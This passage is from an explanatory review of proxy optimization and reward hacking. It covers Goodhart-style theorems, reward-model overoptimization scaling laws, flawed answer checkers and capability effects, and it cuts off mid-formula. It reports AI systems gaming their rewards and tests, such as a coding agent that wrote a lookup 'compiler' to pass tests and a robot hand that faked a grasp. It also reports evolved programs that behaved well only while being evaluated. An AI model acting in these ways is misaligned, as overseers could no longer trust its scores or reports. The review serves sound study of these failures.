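Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case where the damage comes much sooner. In their example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur when the goal value is small. With one choice of parameters, selecting roughly the top candidate in 400 leaves an expected goal value of about 1/400. Contrary to the usual pattern, this value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. When large errors are rarer, only goal values closer to zero produce them, so an extreme score is stronger evidence of a bad candidate. The setup is harsh because nearly worthless candidates have large errors on average, so they score well even before selection.

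Neither example explains where such a dependence would come from, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest feedback between an algorithm and the people who use it. In their small simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose taste drifts toward whatever the user has already seen. The designers' measure gets the user's own taste right but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The setting that scored best on the measure reached 61,099 there but only 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539 on real satisfaction. The loss is large, but it is relative to the best setting, so it does not show that optimizing the measure is worse than picking a setting at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang decline to call the simulation compelling evidence about real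 systems.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full. Training adds more error because models are finite, data are limited and optimizers stop early, so even a perfect objective would not produce a system that fully satisfies it. The resulting gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores, so Maier and colleagues think it unlikely that the gap has a thinner tail than the goal. Without a full description of the goal, nobody can calculate in advance when further optimization will start to cause harm.

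The argument for the gap is convincing, but the step from the gap to harm is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions, and an unavoidable error need not be heavy-tailed. If the error were independent of the goal, even a heavy tail would only bring the system back to the baseline. To support their conclusion, they need a reason to expect the most extreme scores to come from the worst outcomes.

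### Draining what the proxy leaves out

Scarcity is one reason optimizing a proxy can cause harm. If a system can raise its score by taking money, time or attention away from something the proxy ignores, its score will be highest when it has taken the most.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes trade off against each other, so only some combinations are feasible, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to increase the proxy as far as it can.

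If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The main theorem gives the condition under which hitting the floor is a disaster. For any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed, bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, fully optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will push utility below any given level, provided that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be fully optimized along a route that keeps returning to an acceptable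 level of utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give more concrete sufficient conditions. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of scarce resource spent on it. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must eventually fall to zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and an extra unit of any attribute must always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

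If two attributes, A and B, have a sum that cannot exceed 0, and each contributes −e^(−x) to utility when its level is x, then utility is −2 at A = B = 0. A robot that maximizes A by lowering B can gain at most 1 from A's contribution, while the loss from B grows exponentially. If B can fall no lower than −5, utility ends near −148. If the limit is −10, it ends near −22,000. The theorem does not apply when the attributes are perfect substitutes. If utility were A + B, the robot could lower B indefinitely without reducing utility, because each unit taken from B would add an equally valuable unit to A.

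Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C), and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, subject to the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is A + B.

Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue and a flourishing community. As it optimizes, it raises A and B together by lowering C and D equally.

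| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, gaining a point of revenue means giving up only a seventh of a point of diversity, so utility rises. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. After that, each trade lowers utility but still raises the proxy, so the system keeps trading.

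A system that breaks down at the start leaves utility at 16. One that breaks down halfway, at (5, 5, 5, 5), leaves it at 20. One that never breaks down finishes at about 14.1, worse than either.

The comparison depends on where the world starts. If it started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, the same finishing point would be a large improvement. Optimizing an incomplete proxy is most dangerous when the things it ignores are in good shape, because there is more to lose.

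### Changing the proxy along the way

The theorem assumes that people choose the proxy once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off.

Letting people revise the proxy doesn't help without further assumptions. Before anyone can respond, a robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute left out of the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy. Only switching the robot off immediately guarantees no loss. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. People can then choose as the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivities, which are those where a little extra resource currently does the most good. Each step then makes the world better, as long as the robot moves slowly enough between revisions and utility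 and constraints are smooth and suitably curved.

In the recommender example, this rule picks A and B at the start because both are scarce and easy to increase. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the rule has nothing more to recommend, so people stop the system there, with a utility of 20. If the system had overshot to (7, 7, 1, 1), the rule would have replaced the proxy with C + D and sent the system back.

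In this example, stopping at the best point is partly luck, because the general guarantee covers only improvement. To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to also assume that the robot changes no attribute outside the current proxy. People then repeatedly pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and let the robot trade between them until no worthwhile trade remains.

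This is difficult for the people in charge. They have to track the attributes they left out, perhaps because those were hard to measure, and judge which attribute matters most at the moment. The system also has to let them change its goal, a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell single out as key.

### From the theorem to the world

The theorem assumes a low floor, competing attributes, and a system that optimizes to the end. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and the recommender example shows how much that changes the result.

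If a law or a contract set a floor of 3 for both diversity and well-being, full optimization of A + B would end with a utility of 18.8, above the starting level of 16. In this example, any floor above 1 is enough to prevent a net loss. Organizations set floors for many things they don't reward, such as workplace safety and food hygiene. But floors only work for attributes that someone thought to protect, and people who choose an incomplete proxy haven't thought of everything.

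Attributes can also support each other instead of competing. A platform with a miserable community loses users and therefore revenue. Suppose that revenue can never exceed three times diversity, and that engagement quality can never exceed three times well-being. The system then maximizes its proxy at about (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), where utility is 17.9, again higher than at the start. Links like these probably explain why many crude targets do little damage. For example, a company that pursues only profit still has to make something people will buy. But a link holds only while the system depends on it, so a platform that could earn its revenue without satisfied users would have no reason to keep them satisfied.

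Finally, most systems stop before they reach the maximum. In the table, utility drops below its starting level only once the proxy passes 14, and the proxy's maximum is 14.14. All of the net harm comes from the last 1% of the score, which a mediocre optimizer would never reach.

This reassurance gets weaker as the proxy leaves out more. In an example with ten attributes under the same constraint, the proxy includes only two. The system starts with 1 in each of those two and 3.5 in each of the other eight, for a utility of 30. As the system raises the proxy, utility peaks at about 31.6, then falls back to 30 when the proxy reaches 10. Over the rest of the proxy's range, almost a third of its maximum of 14.14, utility is below its starting value, and it ends at 14.1. A proxy that covers a fifth of what people care about can therefore do harm well before the optimization is extreme.

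It is also hard to know when to stop. The proxy looks equally good before and after the real objective peaks, so someone has to measure the real objective too. Maier and colleagues are right that a developer can't calculate the turning point beforehand from the proxy alone, but it may still be possible to notice it. A recommender's owners could survey their users every month, and researchers have measured such turning points in language models. The survey's value depends on how reliable it is and whether the damage it reveals can still be undone.

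### Is human value fragile?

The proxies discussed so far all leave something out. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the broader claim that human value is fragile. He argued that optimizing the world for a slightly altered version of an accurate description of what people value could leave almost nothing of value. In one of his examples, a system whose values include everything except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

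In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study how closely a proxy has to match human values to rule out catastrophe. In their model, researchers can guarantee that an AI system's values pass some test of similarity to human values before they deploy it. Cross and colleagues ask whether a proxy could pass this test and still be "catastrophic", meaning that it drives the world to its least valued state as optimization increases without limit.

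The simplest case has a finite number of possible states. A system controls two railway switches, which gives four settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains collide, 0. The proxy has the same values for the first three settings but a value of 1 for the collision. A system that optimizes this proxy will crash the trains, even though the proxy is correct for three of the four settings. In general, if people consider no state perfect, one wrong value is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. The more states people consider perfect, the more errors it takes, because the proxy has to be wrong about all of them as well as the worst state.

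When the possible states form a continuum, optimizing a proxy can lead to catastrophe unless the proxy matches the true values perfectly. The proof constructs a proxy by slightly flattening the true values at the extremes and adding a thin spike at the worst state. The spike can be so thin that any given random test is very unlikely to hit it.

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who let utility fall without limit, Cross and colleagues get their results with bounded values. They also address Neth's 2026 criticism that the older model considers only proxies with missing attributes. A proxy could include everything people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded set of feasible outcomes, optimizing such a proxy can lead to any outcome where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In their example, a system running a restaurant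 values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such proxy leads it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

In the recommender example, a proxy that counts all four attributes can therefore lead to a worse result than one that counts only two. A proxy that weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads to a utility of about 10.3, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

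A hundredfold error is large, however. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that small differences between an AI system's goals and human goals need not be catastrophic. Grace compares learning values with learning faces. Image generators learn from examples what a human face looks like, and they include the nose even though nobody gave them a list of parts.

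The recommender example supports her. If the proxy doubles revenue's proper weight and weights everything else correctly, full optimization yields a utility of 18.9 out of a possible 20. The outcome falls below the starting level of 16 only when revenue gets about four times its proper weight. A small error in the values here causes only a small loss, even with unlimited optimization.

Other small errors do much more harm. Suppose the constraint is now that the four attributes can add up to at most 20, and people value each one at the square root of its level, so extra amounts matter less and less. The best outcome is again (5, 5, 5, 5), worth about 8.9. A proxy that gives revenue a weight of 1.01 and the rest a weight of 1, but leaves out the diminishing returns, leads the system to put all 20 units into revenue. That outcome is worth about 4.5, half of what was possible. The serious mistake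 is leaving out the diminishing returns, rather than the 1% error in the weights, and it would be easy to overlook in ordinary situations, where all four attributes are at moderate levels.

Grace's analogy with faces has a weakness too. An image generator produces faces typical of those it was trained on. If you instead search for the image that a face detector scores highest, you may well get a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face, because a detector that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still be wrong about images unlike any in its training data. The analogy therefore works better for a system that imitates good behaviour than for one that searches widely for whatever scores highest.

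A system that searches more widely is also more likely to find the thin spikes in the proofs. Suppose one in a million possible plans is disastrous but gets a perfect score from the proxy. A system that compares 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares a million has a 63% chance. A search that follows clues toward higher scores might need far fewer attempts, although a very thin spike gives few clues.

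Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that the one in their proof for continuous worlds is not particularly natural. They expect that under a strict test of similarity, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. To say how likely a catastrophe is, we would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes unlikely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of language can make any given proxy as likely or unlikely as one likes.

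## What happens to real performance as optimization and capability rise

A developer can optimize a proxy more strongly by training one model for longer or by choosing the best of more of its answers. The developer can also have a more capable model optimize the same proxy. Writers often merge these two kinds of optimization when they claim that stronger AI systems exploit their rewards more. The evidence on optimizing more strongly with one model is fairly consistent, but the evidence on using more capable models is mixed.

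### A reward model in place of people

Measuring a chatbot's performance on the intended objective throughout optimization would mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a reward model, a language model that scores answers. They defined the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. The gold model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels, and used each one as a proxy.

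The researchers optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model wrote n answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score, which left the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model using the proxy's scores as the reward. The gold model scored the results in both cases but had no influence on them.

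They measured how far optimization had moved the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the answers that the optimized system gives, work out how many times likelier each has become than it was for the original model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

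Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average gold score is set to 0, so R is the gain over that model. The constants α and β differ from proxy to proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off.

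Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. Their curve for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, an infinitely steep slope at the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### The peak and the baseline crossing

Illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 show how the best-of-n curve behaves.

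| Answers compared (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to the baseline at d = 4. In general, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at d = α/β.

Past the peak, every further step of optimization makes the answers worse, but they remain better than the original model's until the crossing. A developer who compared 60,000 answers would still have kept two-thirds of the possible gain. Developers therefore need to know where the peak is to decide when to stop, and where the crossing is to decide whether to use the proxy at all.

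With best-of-n selection, hardly anyone would reach the crossing by accident, because in this example reaching it takes about 160,000 times as many answers per prompt as reaching the peak.

Reinforcement learning leaves less room for error. On its curve, the gain always falls back to zero at e times (about 2.7 times) the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns held far enough, a developer who trained for about 2.7 times as long as the ideal would lose the entire gain, and further training would make the model worse than it was at the start. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves, which may stop holding long before then.

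The same distance d represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more distance to produce a given improvement or a given amount of damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues rule out independent, normally distributed noise as the whole explanation, because with only that noise the gold score would keep rising, as the true value did for the buyer who picked the best of many candidates. They expect most of the decline to be an extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy might give high scores to answers that are far too long.

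If this explanation is right, β mostly measures how badly the proxy handles unfamiliar answers, which fits their finding that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. But they did not test the explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also stop the gold score from rising steadily.

Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance and that more data helped beyond that point, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached, with n up to 8,192.

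That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so extra data is a weak remedy. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed:

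gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true values, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further improvement. For best-of-n selection, the number of answers worth comparing can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The limit does not show how far a bad proxy could push the result down after gains stop.

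### Which of these findings have held up

Performance also rises and then falls under some newer methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues also fits these methods. They had no gold model, so they measured performance as the share of answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, preferred to reference answers. A quadratic curve in d fit with similar error, so the results support the hump shape more strongly than the particular formula.

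Larger proxies have also helped in repeated rounds of training on feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to better gold scores than models with 70 million.

But a more accurate proxy doesn't always produce a better model within a fixed training budget. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) traces this to reward variance. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model tends to write, training is slow, even if the scores are accurate. In some of the experiments, a flawed proxy led to better results than the true reward. An early comparison of two proxies may therefore favour the one that improves the model faster, even if it would do more damage later.

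### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

All of this assumes that the gold score is what people want. One sample question in the paper by Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy rated "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

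A single question proves little because, as Gao and colleagues note, individual questions are much noisier than the averages. But most people would prefer the sponge, so by their standards the gold model was wrong. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and people.

People's ratings can also differ from what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the raters approved. A gold model that imitates such ratings would not reveal the mistake.

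Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. Their proxies and gold model shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes, ones that human judges would not make. This probably makes the proxies look safer than they would be if people judged the answers. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different model families, which reduces the concern, but they too used no human labels. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the proxy, so their results apply less directly to reinforcement learning.

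### When a program checks the answers

Developers now often train language models with a program that checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests. This avoids the guesswork of a reward model only if the program checks the right thing. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true score exactly, without a gold model.

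Their task concerns rules that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features of the situation that led to it. There are ten features and only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true score goes up when the model cites those features and down when it cites irrelevant ones.

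The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several flawed checkers, starting each run from a true score of 0.731 on held-out rules.

| What the checker rewards | Final score from the checker | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The features that matter, without extras | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| The features that matter, extras allowed | 0.974 | 0.692 |
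| Only the correct decision, allow or block | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second checker gives full marks for citing every feature, because the full list is always enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight features when only three mattered. An explanation like that gets full marks from the checker but only about 0.55 on the true score, before any other penalties.

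Training with this proxy checker left the model's true score modestly below its starting point. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings and found damage in all 10 runs, though its size varied and it was statistically clear in 7. They define damage as the shortfall from training with the exact checker, so a damaged model can still be better than when it started. The repeats therefore support the claim that this kind of checker does harm relative to a good one more firmly than the claim that it leaves the model worse than no training.

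Other flaws did little or no damage. A checker that could not tell some related features apart still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training with it raised the true score to between 0.81 and 0.84. The checker that looked only at the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The model's final true score was within the margin of error of its starting score.

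*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar range of outcomes on a simpler task with errors deliberately added to the checker. Depending on their pattern, the errors slowed learning, capped it or made performance collapse. The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. Arunkumar and colleagues had more success predicting the outcome by measuring, before training, how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations and whether it tends to score explanations too high.

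The average reward a checker gives can rise while correct answers become rarer. Suppose a checker gives one point for each answer it accepts and never rejects a correct one. At first, it accepts 50% of a model's answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After the model is trained, the checker accepts 70%, but 40% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen by 20 percentage points, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 42%.

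Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Write p for the share of answers that the checker accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the loss from accepted answers turning into wrong ones, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because as the model produces more of them, more of the reward signal comes from them. Moya and colleagues saw reward rise and correctness fall in a language model too.

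They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. The record looks the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong, so more logging doesn't help. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers in another way. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Real checkers do, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this as especially common in mathematics, where rigid matching rules mark many valid answers wrong. These rejections deprive a model of useful feedback, but they don't by themselves reward wrong answers.

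### Giving the same proxy to a more capable system

The best-known evidence that capability makes matters worse comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. They trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action precision, observation noise and training length, though training longer is, strictly speaking, a way of optimizing one model harder.

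"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tested nine flawed proxies. With five of them, more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars at a motorway junction. The intended objective was short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with larger networks learned to hold their cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the cars behind them waiting.

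In some cases the true reward fell suddenly once capability passed a threshold, which is worrying because tests on weaker agents would not have revealed the drop. Four of the nine proxies showed no such decline. The researchers had also chosen proxies with flaws to exploit, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere.

By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both models, though the larger one started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They saw a similar pattern with a much larger proxy, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

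*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) complicates this. It describes models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on the verdicts of another language model. When this judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest model reached the highest score but also began to decline first, at around step 130. The model with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training. When the judge answered without reasoning, larger models did better across the sizes studied.

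The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because one measures distance from the original model and the other counts training steps. A larger model might reach the same distance in fewer steps. Gao and colleagues found the opposite, with their larger model moving less far in the same number of steps, but it could be true of other models. Whatever the cause, an earlier peak is a practical problem for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps. The newer study also relies on a learned judge for its true score and does not establish the cause.

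Recent work has also found some evidence of sudden shifts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one environment, visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, together with a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept.

Other recent results point the opposite way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that used the features together. For a database, a visible test might check one type of query, while a hidden test combined several. Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank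 with capability but never disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but some of it may come from a lack of skill. A weak model could build each feature without gaming the tests and then fail to make the features work together. In at least one case there was little doubt that the agent was reward hacking, since it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests. In the benchmark, letting an agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it. The program may still have improved in those settings, because the gap also widens when both scores rise but the visible score rises faster than the hidden one.

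*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that reward hacking decreased with model size in models that handle both images and text. The hacking rate was still 11.9% with the best combination, which used a 32-billion-parameter model, a better reward and clean data.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a general rule that capability makes reward hacking worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes this rule when it proposes a theory to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter", but the rule is true only of some tasks and rewards.

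The results may be mixed because capability helps with both the intended task and the exploit, and helps more with whichever is harder. Smaller networks failed to find the trick of blocking the slip road, so extra capability made that exploit available. In the database task, extra capability made the honest solution available, because building a working database is harder than passing tests of its separate features. If this is right, a stronger model is safest where a weaker one would take an easy shortcut, and most dangerous where the only shortcuts that raise the score are too difficult for weaker models to find.

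Deliberately manipulating the evaluator is one such difficult shortcut. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

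## What working capabilities add to a wrong goal

The experiments with reward models and checkers measured how far a score falls when a system optimizes the wrong thing. Outside an experiment, the harm also depends on how long the system runs before someone stops it, how widely it acts, and what happens when people try to correct it. A system that works but has the wrong goal tends to be worse than a broken one in all three respects, though each has exceptions.

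### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A broken system's errors often have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel out. Suppose the delivery robot takes 10,000 steps of one metre each. If each step goes in a random direction, the robot typically ends up about 100 metres from where it started, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every step goes toward the wrong address, it ends up 10 kilometres away.

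Skill lets a machine keep pursuing a wrong goal when conditions change. A robot that plans its route will find a way around a closed road and carry on to the wrong address. Some broken machines also err steadily without any skill. A heater with a jammed switch keeps warming the room, but it stops when a fuse blows. Even a single random movement can cause permanent damage, though, if it takes a robot into traffic.

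Goal failures also tend to last longer because they are harder to see. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one that human labelers approved of. Researchers at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labelers chose the best of several summaries, with instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the news. The researchers disagreed with the labelers, and suspected that they looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

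A summarizer that produced nonsense would have failed this check immediately. But the hidden failure did little damage here, and it made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original model.

A wrong goal by itself extends a system's reach only if the system can use its skills to spread or gain access to more things. Suppose a company runs 100 robots, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day, independently of the others. On average one robot is out of action, and the company will never see all 100 fail together. Now suppose the robots work perfectly except on 1% of days, when a fault in their shared software gives all of them the same wrong goal. The average is still one failed robot a day, but the failures come a hundred at a time, which is worse if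 the company has only a few spare drivers. This difference comes from the shared software, not the wrong goal, since a bad software update can also crash every robot at once.

Correcting a wrong goal also differs from repairing a broken part, which usually restores the old behaviour. Feedback helps only if it distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one, as the few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that penalizing bad behaviour also rewards bad behaviour that goes unnoticed. After several rounds of penalties, supervisors may find it hard to tell an improved system from one that misbehaves more subtly.

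This can happen without any intention to deceive. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

### A better map to the wrong place

Improving a broken system helps almost by definition, but Ngo and colleagues explain why improving a system with the wrong goal may not. Their example is a system that plans ahead using two learned parts. A transition model predicts which state of the world will follow from the current state and a given action. A reward model estimates how good each state is. PlaNet, an agent other researchers built in 2018, works this way. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward, and refines the sequences that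 look best.

Errors in the transition model make the planner less competent, so correcting them reduces capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate transition model makes the planner better at reaching the wrong goal.

Suppose the delivery robot plans this way and its reward model gives full marks for reaching the customer's billing address, which is the right address except for gifts. A correct delivery is worth 3 points, getting lost is worth −1, and leaving a parcel with the wrong person is worth −5.

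| | Poor map | Good map |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the card address | 30% | 95% |
| Average result for an ordinary order | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Average result for a gift | −2.2 | −4.8 |

With these invented numbers, the better map harms gift orders exactly as much as it helps ordinary ones, so it does good overall as long as fewer than half of the orders are gifts. A developer who tested it only on ordinary orders would see the large gain but not the loss.

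Whether it is a mistake to improve a system with a wrong goal depends on how often the wrong goal and the intended one require different actions, and on how much is at stake when they do. The planner's goal is also in a separate part, so an engineer could replace it and keep the good map. Many modern systems are a single neural network with no such division, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far those networks plan toward internal goals at all.

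### The reversed reward

GPT-2 had no separate map either, but Ziegler and colleagues ran into something similar while training it on another task. The model had to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy tone. The researchers trained a reward model on labelers' choices between continuations, then trained GPT-2 to maximize

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, and π/ρ is the tuned model's probability of writing it divided by the original model's. The second term penalizes KL divergence from the original model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

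The penalty kept the text fluent. Without it, in a test that used an automatic measure of positive tone, the model produced meaningless strings of cheerful words, such as "easily easily easily!", that scored well.

A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because reversing the whole formula gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for writing text that the original model would hardly ever have written. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which cancelled the reversal of that term.

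OpenAI never published the faulty code. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video, offers a plausible reconstruction. The penalty's sign flipped twice, once by itself and once along with everything else, so the model trained on

−r − β log(π/ρ).

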